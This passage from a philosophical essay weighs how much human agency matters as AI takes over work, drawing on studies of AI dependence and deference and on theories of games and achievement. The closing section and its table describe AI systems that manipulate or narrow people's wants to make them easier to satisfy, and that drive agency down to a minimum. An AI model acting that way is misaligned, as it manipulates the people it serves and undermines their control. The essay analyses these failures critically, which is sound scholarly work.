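The first trial probably exaggerates the effect. It excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants with AI could pass that check by copying answers. The second trial used an unaided pretest instead, and its difference in skipping could easily be due to chance. There, 61% of the AI group said they mainly asked for answers, and these people did worst, solving 65% of the final problems. But they chose to use the AI that way, so they may have differed from the others to begin with.

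The solve rates measure ability, and part of the gap may come from missed practice, which an ordinary answer sheet could also have caused. Skipping is better evidence of what people want, because it shows who was willing to try. But someone who has just lost a helpful tool may skip a problem out of irritation and still like doing things herself as much as before.

Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations that matter more for the ten-year vote. After watching a machine finish a task in seconds, people may feel that their own work is slower and harder than it used to be. And people who never struggle alone may not learn what they can do. Either process could reduce the demand for agency without anyone deciding that agency was unimportant.

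Habit is easier to see in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), in which Yu, Cheng and colleagues ran three studies with 2,691 participants. In one of them, 592 people first did two tasks with AI, did two tasks alone, or filled out a personality questionnaire. They then chose whether to use AI on two easy tasks, such as naming an Olympic medalist. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of the later tasks, and those who had started alone used it on 27.7%. Starting alone did not reduce AI use below that of the questionnaire group, so the difference came from starting with AI. People who used AI on the easy tasks took about seven seconds longer than people who didn't.

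Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this may be simple inertia, and they measured it only within a single session. People may also have good reasons to use a tool that saves no time, such as wanting to make a task less tiring. In a companion study of 1,237 people, *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), participants assigned to use AI took about as long as those who worked alone, but reported less mental effort.

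*The efficiency-gain illusion* also has more direct evidence of what people want. One group, asked how they would prefer to do a set of tasks, chose AI for 33% of them. A different group, who actually did the tasks, used AI for 47%. For the easy versions, the figures were 20% and 38%. The groups contained different people, and the first didn't have to act on its stated preferences, but the gap still suggests that a region that inferred its residents' wishes from how often they used AI would overestimate how much they wanted to delegate.

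### Surrender and approval

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with little or no scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of the work, for example to a calculator, but keeps thinking about the problem. Their participants worked on seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

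In the first of three experiments, 359 people worked either alone or with a chatbot they could consult. The experimenters had secretly set the chatbot to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. Those who consulted it followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time. Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

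In a later experiment, participants earned 20 cents for each correct answer and learned after every puzzle whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20% in the group without payment or feedback. People could therefore check more than they usually did, and they did so when they were paid for correct answers and told when they were wrong.

Across all the experiments, Shaw and Nave report that people surrendered in 73% of the cases in which they consulted a faulty chatbot. That figure is probably too high, because it includes anyone who gave the chatbot's wrong answer, and many people would have given the same answer alone. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% better measures the harm done by the bad advice. Shaw and Nave also say that surrender is not inherently irrational, since deferring to a system that is usually right can be the best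 choice.

None of this shows that people wanted to give up their judgement. Shaw told the website PsyPost that users often slip into cognitive surrender without realising it (Dolan, 2026, *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*). If he is right, much of this deference is not a choice, so it isn't evidence that people want less agency.

Evidence from outside the laboratory comes from *Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Sharma, McCain and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude. They used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a user would come to believe something false, make value judgements that were not really her own, or act against her values. In one pattern, people asked Claude for the exact wording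 of romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges and appeared to send the messages with few changes.

Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. Some users later regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". Confirmed cases of people acting against their values appeared in only 0.018% of conversations, though many people who regret a message never tell the chatbot.

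In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average. Sharma and colleagues say this may reveal a weakness in training AI on short-term approval, but could also reflect "a robust human desire to defer". Of these findings, this one comes closest to showing that people want less agency. But users rate a conversation before they have lived with its results, so those who later regretted sending a message might have approved of it at first.

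### The cost of a tool nobody uses

A person who knows exactly what she wants may still fail to choose it because an easier option is always available. Fudenberg and Levine (2026), in *Taking the Easy Way Out*, model a junior researcher who can do a short project with an immediate reward or a long one with a larger reward in the next period. She can become skilled by doing either project herself. If she gives it to an AI system, the project is more likely to succeed, but she learns nothing.

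In the model, a person who resists an immediate reward incurs a penalty of α × (τ − r)², where τ is the largest immediate reward she could expect from any available option, r is the immediate reward she expects from the option she takes, and α measures how hard she finds self-control.

Suppose that α is 1 and that each project has a 40% chance of success if she does it herself and an 80% chance with AI. Success is worth 1 on the short project and 1.5 on the long one, after allowing for the delay. Before AI arrives, the short project is worth 0.40 to her, and she has no temptation to resist if she chooses it. The long project is worth 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.60, minus a self-control cost of 0.4² = 0.16, which leaves 0.44, so she chooses the long project.

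| Option | Value before AI | Value once AI is available |
|---|---|---|
| Short project, done herself | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Long project, done herself | 0.44 | −0.04 |
| Short project, done by AI | – | 0.80 |
| Long project, done by AI | – | 0.56 |

Once AI is available, she could expect an immediate reward of 0.8, so working on her own requires more self-control. If she cares enough about the future, she will still do her own work to become skilled, but she will now switch to the short project, which is worth 0.24 to her instead of −0.04. Fudenberg and Levine call this *reversal*. Although she never uses the AI, its availability leaves her worse off. If she cares less about the future, she gives the short project to the AI and stays unskilled.

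The reversal happens only if self-control becomes harder as the temptation grows. The arrival of AI lowers the value of the short project by 0.16 and the long one by 0.48, because the effort of self-control rises with the square of the reward the researcher passes up. If it rose linearly, both projects would lose the same amount and their order could not change. The model can also produce the opposite result, where a researcher who would have stayed unskilled decides to learn once AI is available. Even then she is worse off, because AI has only made staying unskilled less attractive.

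The paper is theoretical and doesn't estimate how strong such temptations are, but it gives good reason to doubt that people always want what they choose. We could check by asking the researcher whether she would like somebody to lock the AI away until she has finished. If she would, she is tempted by it but does not endorse using it; otherwise, she may prefer the easier life.

### Four tests for a preference

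A resident says she would rather let machines do something she used to do herself. Before treating this as evidence that agency matters little to her, the region can check whether she would still prefer it if four things changed.

The most obvious test is whether the preference survives full information. Many people misjudge what delegation gives them. In the study by Yu and colleagues, people expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) notes that fluent help can also make learners think they have learned more than they have. A general warning may therefore achieve little, and showing the resident her own times and unaided results would be better. If she learns that she is saving no time and stops delegating, her preference rested on a mistake. If she says she already knew that and likes the break, her preference passes the test.

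She should also spend some time without the tool. The trials by Liu and colleagues measured people within minutes of losing it, when annoyance was probably at its peak, so a few weeks would be more informative. The tool should be out of reach, since in Fudenberg and Levine's model just having it available makes working alone less pleasant. This test is imperfect because people can adapt to being without a tool as well as to having one. Mill proposed comparing two pleasures by asking people who know both, so it seems right to give her view the most weight when she has recent experience of both arrangements.

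Someone who has not cooked for ten years will naturally prefer a machine's dinner to her own burnt one. A fair test is whether she would still prefer it after a month of lessons to regain her skill. Declining the lessons doesn't prove that her preference is distorted, because learning takes effort and she may have better things to do. We can learn little from this test about people who never had the skill or can't regain it.

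Finally, she needs a real alternative. If every clinic staffed by people has closed, choosing an AI doctor doesn't show what she prefers. A token alternative, such as one human doctor with a two-year waiting list, would not be enough. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) describes how alternatives can fade without anyone removing them. Each time a person takes her troubles to an AI system instead of a friend, going back to the friend becomes a little harder.

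A preference that passes all four tests is very probably the resident's own. But it cannot settle whether agency has intrinsic value, and neither can a failed test or the price people pay for control.

### Arithmetic, navigation and moral decisions

Most adults who use a calculator would pass easily. They know what it does, can manage without it for a week, could relearn long division in an evening, and always have pencil and paper. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' skills. But the habit of asking a chatbot for sums like 27 + 56 would probably fail the information test, because almost nobody in the study by Yu and colleagues expected to use AI for such sums, yet many did.

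Children are an exception. A ten-year-old who has never learned fractions has no skill to restore and can't compare doing them with delegating them. Her lack of interest is therefore weak evidence, and there is a good case for teaching her first and letting her decide later.

Navigation is a less clear case. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also cites research in which habitual GPS users had worse spatial memory and a steeper decline over three years, though this correlation doesn't prove that GPS was the cause. A driver who learns this might still keep her GPS, and that would be a considered choice. Or she might switch it off for a month, start to recognise streets, and find that she likes knowing her own city. Sharma and colleagues argue that losing a skill such as steering by the stars does not disempower people who have GPS, because they can still understand their situation and act on their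 values. That seems right as long as they still have alternatives, but if the council takes down the road signs because every car has a screen, drivers will no longer be choosing to rely on GPS.

Moral decisions are the hardest to test. Suppose a man asks an AI system whether to move his mother into a care home, and does what it recommends. If he wanted facts about the home or a second opinion, he has given up little. People have long taken such questions to priests, doctors and sensible friends, and Sharma and colleagues accept that adults sometimes choose to defer. But suppose he has let the system settle every serious moral question for ten years. To decide whether he minds, he needs the same judgement he has stopped exercising, and he may have lost part of it. A driver who has forgotten the streets doesn't have this problem, because she can still judge whether that bothers her.

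The region should therefore ask for stronger evidence before it accepts a standing wish to delegate moral decisions. It could ask people before they start delegating, while their judgement is still practised, and ask again at intervals, after they have spent a period deciding for themselves. It need not worry about a single considered request to be told what to do.

### Overriding a choice or mistaking dependence for consent

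The region can err by refusing to believe people who say they want fewer decisions. A mother who cares for a disabled son might let an AI system handle the benefit forms, the school's letters and the family budget. An official who told her that her preference was adaptive, and that she would flourish by filling in the forms herself, would be insulting and wrong. Some participants in the lottery experiment by Freundt and colleagues were willing to pay to avoid choosing, so a wish to be spared decisions need not come from years of relying on machines.

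It can also err by believing people too easily. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of how young adults understand dependence on AI, one dependent user called AI "the first thing" that comes to mind when they have a question. Dependent users also reported distress when chatbots were unavailable. Distress alone doesn't show that they want to be less dependent, since most people who need glasses would be distressed to lose them but don't want to need them less. It is more worrying if a user would rather depend on the chatbot less but can't cut down, because her daily use then looks like consent even though she doesn't endorse it.

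Any practical test will sometimes mistake dependence for a considered wish, or the reverse. Suppose that 1,000 residents say they want to delegate more, of whom 800 have thought it through and 200 are merely dependent. A fairly good test might identify 70% of the dependent residents and wrongly flag 20% of the others, which makes 140 dependent residents and 160 who meant what they said. If the region then prevented all 300 from delegating more, it would override 160 considered wishes to correct 140 distorted ones.

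These invented numbers support a mild response to a failed test. The region could offer the 300 flagged residents their usage records, a refresher course or a month without the tool, and then accept their answer. The 160 would lose a little time, while many of the 140 might change their minds. Compulsion would be justified only if the evidence were much better or the loss were irreversible.

The ten-year vote is harder to check because a whole region can't easily try living without its hospital system. But a few districts could switch to the shared plan for two years at a time, with enough training for people to do the work well. If residents who had recently lived under both plans still valued agency at 0.1, the region would have good reason to accept it. If their valuation rose to 0.2, the shared plan would come first again, and the region should not treat the original vote as final.

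## Check whether games and chosen difficulty can replace needed work

In the ten years between the region's two votes, residents who no longer run the hospitals and schools would have a lot of free time. Some would watch films. Others would take up climbing, chess or carpentry, which involve making decisions, exerting effort and getting better at something hard. If that counts as agency, the AI-run plan preserves more agency than its score of 20 suggests, and there is less reason to keep people in needed work, whose results somebody would miss if nobody did it.

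With a constant weight of 0.25, the self-run plan scores 90, the shared plan 95 and the AI-run plan 90. A point of agency is worth a quarter of a point of welfare, so the AI-run plan can overcome its 5-point deficit and pass the shared plan only if games restore more than 20 of the 40 points of agency that separate them. The pleasure of playing doesn't raise its score further, because W already includes that pleasure.

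### Suits's definition of a game

The philosopher Bernard Suits defined games in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a dialogue defending the grasshopper of Aesop's fable, who played all summer while the ant worked. The Marginalian (2026) quotes his short definition of playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Suits disagreed with Ludwig Wittgenstein, who had used "game" as his main example of a word that nobody can define by listing what all its instances share.

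The full definition starts with a goal that anyone could describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. Suits calls this the *prelusory goal*, from the Latin for play. *Constitutive rules* then forbid the most efficient ways of reaching it, so a golfer may not carry the ball down the fairway and drop it in. The ways still permitted are the *lusory means*. Finally, the player has the *lusory attitude*, which means she accepts the rules because they make the game possible.

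A person's attitude toward a difficulty distinguishes games from hardship. In *Games and the Good* (2006), a pair of papers by the philosophers Thomas Hurka and John Tasioulas, Hurka gives the example of a farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine. The farmer isn't playing a game, because he would use a more efficient method if he could. Similarly, a clinician who diagnoses patients unaided because the diagnostic system has crashed is working, but she is playing if she spends Sunday diagnosing old cases and chooses not to look at the system's answers.

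Suits also imagined a utopia in which people can have anything useful without effort. They would have no reason to do anything except for its own sake, and he argued that they would mostly play games. One of them builds houses by carpentry, although he could order them by telepathy, because carpentry takes more skill. Suits concluded that playing games is the supreme good. Hurka rejects this and defends the weaker claim that it is one good among several. His claim is more plausible, since people in utopia could also love their children and listen to music, and it is enough to support the AI-run plan.

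Erspamer and Ridge argue that the utopia contradicts Suits's definition of a game, which requires inefficiency, because he defines inefficiency in a way that rules it out where nothing is scarce. Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), the philosopher John Danaher's blog, sets out Christopher Yorke's argument that the utopia is unintelligible because nobody can say what its games would be like. Neither objection weakens the regional case much, because residents still have only 24 hours in a day, so they can waste time and effort, and they can play games that already exist.

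The end of the book is harder to dismiss. Suits's grasshopper foresees that some people in utopia will decide life isn't worth living if it is only a game. Research Outreach's *Envisioning Utopia* (2020) says this leaves readers with "a choice between delusion and oblivion". People must either persuade themselves that their carpentry is necessary or give up. Suits was guessing about how people would react, but even he, the leading defender of a life of games, thought some players would want their work to be needed.

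### Why difficulty might be worth having

Hurka gives two reasons for thinking that difficult activities are good in themselves. First, people admire achievements, which differ from tying a shoelace largely because they are harder. Second, users of the experience machine never really accomplish anything. From this he infers that realising one's goals in the world is good, and better when many smaller goals have to fit together along the way.

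He illustrates this with a deliberately artificial count. Suppose a woman reaches one large goal through two smaller ones, and each of those through two smaller still. Each goal she reaches is worth one unit, plus one for every goal below it that served as a means. The four lowest goals are worth 1 each, the two in the middle 3 each, and the top one 7, for a total of 17. Seven unconnected goals would be worth only 7. If bad luck keeps her from reaching the top goal, the total is 10. If she could reach the top goal by pressing a button, it might be worth only 1.

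The count does not depend on what the top goal is, whether a harvest or a checkmate. Hurka therefore calls games the clearest example of a value that lies wholly in the process. He adds that people who play for love of the game choose it *because* it is hard, and he thinks loving a good thing for what makes it good is a further good.

Gwendolyn Bradford developed a fuller theory in *Achievement* (2015). She defines an achievement as a difficult process that competently produces some result, and a process is difficult if it takes a lot of effort. The effort matters because it exercises capacities that are central to being human, especially the will and reason. The result can be worthless in itself. This emphasis on effort suits the region better than Hurka's count, because most residents will be beginners at most things, and a beginner who struggles up an easy cliff can achieve a good deal.

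Tasioulas disagrees about which good in games is more basic. His abstract for *Games and the Good* says that the primary good within games is "play, not achievement". On this view, winning at chess is worth something only because playing chess is already worthwhile. *Games and the Good Life* argues that neither account is exactly right. The dispute affects the region because A counts effort, skill and control. If the main good in games is play, a relaxed afternoon of cards may be very good for a resident but add little to her agency score.

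The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's *Games: Agency as Art* (2020) connects games to agency most directly. A player takes on a temporary goal, along with abilities and limits set by the designer. For example, two friends who are usually considerate may try to destroy each other's armies until a board game ends. Many players don't care much about winning for its own sake, but adopt the wish to win because they can't enjoy the struggle without it. Moontower Meta's *Agency as Art*, a reader's notes on the book, stresses that a game can record a way of acting, as a painting records a sight, and so let people try out forms of agency they might never have found alone.

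Nguyen argues against Hurka that difficulty is commonplace, and that if games are good because they are hard, equally hard work that is also useful will always be better. In a commentary on the book, Hurka (2022) agrees that games let people experience grace or elegance in their own actions, but he doubts that this explains as much of the value of games as difficult achievement does. Nguyen answers in *Defending Games* that games have several kinds of value, including achievement, beauty, education and fitness, and that all of these lie in the struggle against obstacles.

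Hurka's and Nguyen's views both raise a problem for the AI-run plan. On Hurka's view, games are a second-best substitute for needed work. On Nguyen's view, games offer something that jobs rarely do, but if what they offer is an experience of one's own elegance, much of it belongs under W. A game's designer also chooses its goals, so a resident who spends her days in games designed by an AI system may use a great deal of skill but, apart from picking the game, decides little about what the skill is for.

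### When machines do everything else

Danaher has defended a life of games as an answer to automation. In a 2016 outline on Philosophical Disquisitions, he argued that people exaggerate how pleasant work is, but that automation threatens sources of meaning well beyond it, and that the best hope may lie in games and virtual worlds. In *Automation and Utopia*, Danaher (2019) argues that a world without work can be good if people handle it well, because it would free them from the misery of their jobs and give them time to create and explore. He has a point about jobs, and a fair comparison of games with needed work would include call-centre work as well as surgery.

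In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) goes further and imagines a "post-instrumental" condition in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. *New Book Summary* explains his distinction between *shallow redundancy*, in which people lose their jobs to machines, and *deep redundancy*, in which much of what they do in their free time loses its point as well. People exercise partly to stay healthy and study partly to know things. If a pill could keep them fit and a machine could put the knowledge into their heads, they would need another reason to run or read.

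The AI-run region has shallow redundancy and only the beginnings of deep redundancy. Its residents still have to exercise to stay fit, so they have more real goals left than the inhabitants of Bostrom's world.

Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes how Bostrom offers different activities to people with increasingly strict ideas of what would count as cheating.

| What a person wants | What could provide it |
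|---|---|
| Something besides artificially induced bliss | Art, scientific truths, a good cup of tea |
| Excitement and a chance of failing | Sport, games, climbing Everest |
| To make a difference to somebody | Another person's pledge to be sad unless she climbs Everest |
| A difference that nobody arranged for her benefit | Religious ritual, or carrying out a grandmother's last wish |

Only some of these would raise A. Appreciating Shakespeare takes judgement but changes nothing outside the reader's head. Climbing clearly involves agency. A machine cannot take over rituals or last wishes, because it matters who carries them out. The same is true of an apology or a parent's bedtime story. But residents already have these under the AI-run plan, as part of the private life that gives them their 20 points. Bostrom's best examples therefore restore little of what residents lost.

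Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, discussed similar questions in his "fun theory" posts on the website LessWrong in 2008 and 2009. In "High Challenge", he argues that life shouldn't always get easier, for the same reason that video games shouldn't, and that progress should replace dull work with better challenges. "The Amputation of Destiny" is more pessimistic. It complains that in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, where vastly superior machine Minds run a pleasant civilisation, the humans are no longer the main characters in their own story. More games wouldn't help with that, because the Minds would still make every decision that shapes the civilisation.

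Chapman (2026), in *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe*, expects people to lose much less. A eucatastrophe is a sudden turn for the better, and he asks what would matter to people if superintelligent AI solved all their problems. He thinks work is meaningful only for a minority, while many others enjoy the company rather than the work itself. People could recreate the company without the tedium, perhaps in an improved form of village life. He also observes that old sources of meaning fade all the time and new ones replace them.

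Chapman gives no figures for the size of the minority, and it may include many of the region's clinicians and teachers. His argument is also about meaning, not agency. A villager who spends her days among friends may find her life meaningful while deciding little that affects anyone else. If he is right, that is a good reason to trust the AI-run plan's welfare score of 85, but not to raise its agency score.

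### Real stakes

Nobody goes hungry if a player loses a game, which is the most obvious difference between games and needed work. Hurka accepts that this makes games a lesser good. He uses Derek Parfit's example of someone who spends his life working to preserve Venice. If Venice survives because of him, that makes his work better in itself, as well as more useful. Hurka concludes that Garry Kasparov deserves less admiration than Nelson Mandela. People in a utopia could copy everything a farmer or doctor does today, but they wouldn't be feeding or curing anyone.

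He still thinks such a utopia could be better overall than any world that needs farmers and doctors. It would be perverse to keep a disease going so that doctors could cure it. G. E. Moore similarly argued that compassion is better when the suffering is real, but that nobody should wish for suffering in order to have more compassion. The reply is convincing, but it concedes that an hour of play is worth less than an equally difficult hour of curing people.

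Bostrom's pledges are meant to restore stakes to chosen challenges. Person A arranges to be miserable unless person B climbs a mountain, so B's climb matters to A. Astral Codex Ten finds this gimmicky, which seems right, since A could just not make the pledge. A football club is a better example because people didn't start caring about it in order to give the goalkeeper a purpose. Her team-mates rely on her, and thousands of supporters will be unhappy if she lets the ball in.

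Bostrom also briefly mentions zones where utopia's safety systems don't operate, so a climber who falls can die. That danger doesn't make the climb useful. Astral Codex Ten points out that someone would also have to decide what happens when a dying climber begs for rescue.

### Obstacles that anyone can remove

A resident who gets bored halfway through building a boat by hand can ask a machine to finish it. A farmer who depends on his harvest has no such option, which is part of what makes his effort serious.

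Defenders of games can reply that voluntary effort shows more agency than effort made out of necessity. The boat builder and the marathon runner keep going even though they could stop at any moment, while the farmer has no choice. Most people can also leave their jobs, and being free to resign doesn't make a doctor's work less real.

This reply is good for people with plenty of self-discipline but weaker for everyone else, because in Fudenberg and Levine's model, just having an easier option makes it harder for people to keep working by themselves. A region that relied on chosen difficulty would therefore need ways for people to commit themselves, such as leagues, classes and boats built by neighbours who expect one another on Saturday. Even then, some residents would quit. Nobody has to replace a chess player who gives up, as they would a doctor who resigns, so A could easily fall without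 anyone noticing.

### Goals that aren't worth reaching

Most people would not admire a man who spent forty years counting blades of grass, however much effort it took. This suggests that achievement requires a goal worth reaching, not just difficulty.

Hurka's model can explain some of this without looking at the goal. Counting grass repeats one simple step, and he is willing to deny significant value to achievements whose parts are all of the same repetitive type. Chess requires many kinds of judgement, and each plan depends on others. He also points out that people respect difficult work with trivial aims. A manager who wins market share for Coke or Pepsi through years of fine decisions has done something impressive, even though it makes no difference to the world which one people drink.

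An elaborate and skilfully organised genocide is a more troublesome example, because it is difficult too. Hurka considers it possible that difficulty adds value even there, but he offers anyone who disagrees the weaker claim that difficulty adds value only when the aim is good or neutral. The weaker claim still covers games, but it makes the value of difficulty depend on the goal. Someone who accepts that a bad goal can cancel the value of an effort may well suspect that a pointless goal reduces it. Tasioulas can avoid this suspicion by saying that play makes the goal worth pursuing, but then a game gives a resident very little once she has stopped enjoying it.

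### Chess after the engines

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov, then the world champion, in 1997. Today a free program on a phone can beat any human, but people have kept playing. Chess.com announced in December 2022 that it had passed 100 million registered members. That figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that people abandon an activity once machines do it better. It can't show that engines made chess more attractive, because not all registered members are active players, and the pandemic and a popular television series brought in many of them.

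Suits's definition helps to explain why. The rules of chess already excluded easy ways of trapping the opponent's king, such as moving twice in a row. Asking an engine for moves became another forbidden method, and players who do it get banned for cheating. Nobody needed the checkmates themselves, so players lost nothing when engines could produce better ones, as many as anyone wanted.

*All Play and No Work?* argues that the mere existence of capable AI systems would undermine the meaning and value of human work, even if people kept working, and it treats the utopia of games as a retreat. Chess is some evidence against extending this worry to games, since people still play it although computers can beat the best players. But the Go champion Lee Sedol retired three years after losing to the program AlphaGo in 2016, saying that AI was an entity nobody could defeat. A machine can put the goal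 of being the best in the world out of reach, but it doesn't stop a club player from trying to beat her brother-in-law.

Astral Codex Ten describes a different hypothetical threat, in which scientists understand bodies and training so well that a computer can predict exactly how much any weightlifter will ever lift. Competition would then lose much of its suspense. Chess is less vulnerable, because even a perfect engine couldn't predict which of two club players will blunder.

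The main limit of the chess evidence is that nearly all of those members also have work or school. Chess shows that a hobby can survive machines that are far better at it, but we know much less about whether hobbies can be the most demanding thing in most people's lives for fifty years.

### Mathematics after AI proofs

Mathematics has always looked a little like a game, since people often work on hard problems for the love of it. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations that describe how fluids flow. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration. One of them, Terence Tao, also posted it on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao 2026). It had over 7,000 signatures within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment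 of AI in Mathematics"* (2026).

The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but they object that solving a problem was only ever "a tool and proxy" for understanding. A famous problem used to be solved when somebody had a new idea, and other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the idea until students could learn it. Supervisors also choose problems mainly to develop students' skills. If companies produce answers faster than anyone can absorb them, understanding may not follow. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, reports that the signatories see mathematics as a test case for other professions.

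In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) reject the suggestion that mathematicians could keep playing, as chess players did when computers surpassed them. They agree that a game's point can lie in the process, and that a well-played game of Go can be an achievement even in defeat. But they think mathematics aims to produce something outside the activity: proofs that people can understand and use. A computer-checked formal proof gives certainty, but they would call it an answer and not yet a solution if nobody can follow it.

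They seem right that mathematics isn't merely a game. Chess players lost nothing when engines found better moves, because the moves had no other use. But when a machine proves a theorem that a mathematician has worked on for ten years, it takes away her chance to give the world something it lacked. She can still prove the theorem without looking at the machine's proof, but nobody will need her to, just as nobody needs the farming in Hurka's utopia.

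*Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) shows how much chosen difficulty can still provide. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He started with the case of cubes, not knowing that Leonhard Euler had settled it over 200 years earlier. He looked at the gaps between the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125, which are 7, 19, 37 and 61. The gaps between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next gaps are all 6. He then found that taking gaps repeatedly between *n*th powers always leads to the constant *n*! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*). He proved nothing about Fermat's theorem, but the work helped him understand the subject much better when he met it at school.

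An existing answer does a child no harm as long as she doesn't look it up. But this part of Gowers's story supports the medallists on the value of struggling with problems. He refused to sign because he doesn't accept that understanding is the one right aim. Some mathematicians solve problems because they want to understand, while others, including Gowers, lean towards wanting to solve problems and see understanding as the means. The second group has more to lose, since an AI proof can help someone who wants to understand a problem but takes the task away from someone who wanted to solve it.

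This has also happened to Gowers's own research. His group in Cambridge tried to get computers to prove theorems by studying how people prove them. Language models now prove theorems without those insights, so the group has lost one of its main reasons for the work. He still considers it a valuable intellectual exercise, but it has moved some way from needed work towards chosen difficulty.

Part of the medallists' case is instrumental. *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn 2026) argues that understanding and usefulness are inseparable, because people who lack understanding can't work out which questions to ask. If so, AI proofs that nobody understands will also lead to worse results, and W should include that loss. In *Proofs and Prompts*, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies that mathematicians have long relied on arguments too large for any one person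 to absorb, and that it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what AI produces. This demanding work would be needed only until AI systems can explain their proofs better than the mathematicians can.

### How many points games could restore

Suppose first that all 40 points between the shared plan and the AI-run plan come from skilled work, and that residents replace every hour of that work with an equally demanding game. If Hurka is right, an hour of play is worth less than an hour of needed work. The AI-run plan would be better overall if play had 60% of the value of work, because games would restore 24 points, but worse if play had 40%, because they would restore only 16.

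But the AI-run plan also takes away residents' say over how the region runs, and this accounts for most of the fall in A from 80 to 20. If it also accounts for most of the last 40 points, the split might be 24 for shared decisions and 16 for skilled work. Games can't replace shared decisions, because running an imaginary region gives nobody any influence over the real one. Even if games fully made up for the lost skilled work, A would rise only to 36, and the AI-run plan would score 94, one point less than the shared plan.

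The AI-run plan could still win if games are more demanding than people's jobs were. Someone who spent her working life copying figures between forms may become a serious climber and have more agency than before. If residents gained one and a half times as much from games as they had lost from skilled work, games would restore 24 points and the AI-run plan would lead by one. Danaher and Chapman would probably expect something like this. But residents can play under the shared plan too. If games add 5 points of agency there, they have to add more than 25 under the AI-run plan for it to lead.

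The target also depends on the weight. The AI-run plan overtakes the shared plan when games restore more than 40 − 5/*w* points.

| Weight *w* | Points that games must restore |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | More than 6.7 |
| 0.20 | More than 15 |
| 0.25 | More than 20 |
| 0.40 | More than 27.5 |

If a councillor gives agency a weight of 0.15, a good network of sports clubs and workshops might be enough to justify the AI-run plan. If she gives it 0.4, games would need to restore over two-thirds of the lost agency, and chess and mathematics give her little reason to expect that.

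She would do better to change what the AI-run plan leaves to residents. Letting them keep the power to set the region's priorities and dismiss the system might restore 12 of the 24 points lost from shared decisions, and games would then have to supply only a little over 8. But residents might set worse priorities than the system would, and at a weight of 0.25, each point of welfare lost as a result raises the target by 4.

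## Write human agency into what AI systems aim at

Residents who keep the power to dismiss the region's AI system need a system that will let them use that power and won't gradually turn them into people who would never think of using it. Both depend on the system's *alignment target*, what its developers train or design it to aim at. Every target implies a position on how much agency matters, even if nobody chose that position deliberately.

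| Target | Position on agency it assumes | Likely result in the region | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow instructions | Agency matters as much as the people giving instructions think it does | Whatever residents and officials ask for, one purchase at a time | The system can shape what people ask for |
| Maximise welfare | Agency matters only for its results | AI-run plan | Nobody can correct a mistaken idea of welfare |
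| Keep an agency floor | Agency has priority up to a minimum | Shared plan, if the floor is 50 | The system may push agency down to the floor |
| Maximise human power | Power has priority over everything else | Depends on how designers measure power | People can hold power without deciding anything |
| Leave the weighting for later | None yet | Any plan that residents can still leave | Waiting has costs, and the question may stay open |

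### Serving intentions that the system helps to form

Much AI safety research tries to build systems that do what people intend. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argued that this isn't enough, because such systems will tend to reduce human agency even when they work as designed. Friends, advertising and habit shape people's intentions, and AI systems are starting to as well. A system rewarded for satisfying intentions can earn more reward by serving them better, but also by making them easier to satisfy, such as by leaving people with fewer and more predictable wants. Unless its objective penalizes narrowing what people want, the system may come to do this without anyone planning it.

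Their remedy is to score agency separately from the task. They list the goals that would promote a person's well-being and value each by how good it is for her and how able she is to reach it. Her agency is the sum of these values. A large gain in one goal could then offset the loss of another, so they multiply the value of any goal that an action damages by a factor, ζ, which designers choose. The system picks the action with the highest total of task reward and agency.

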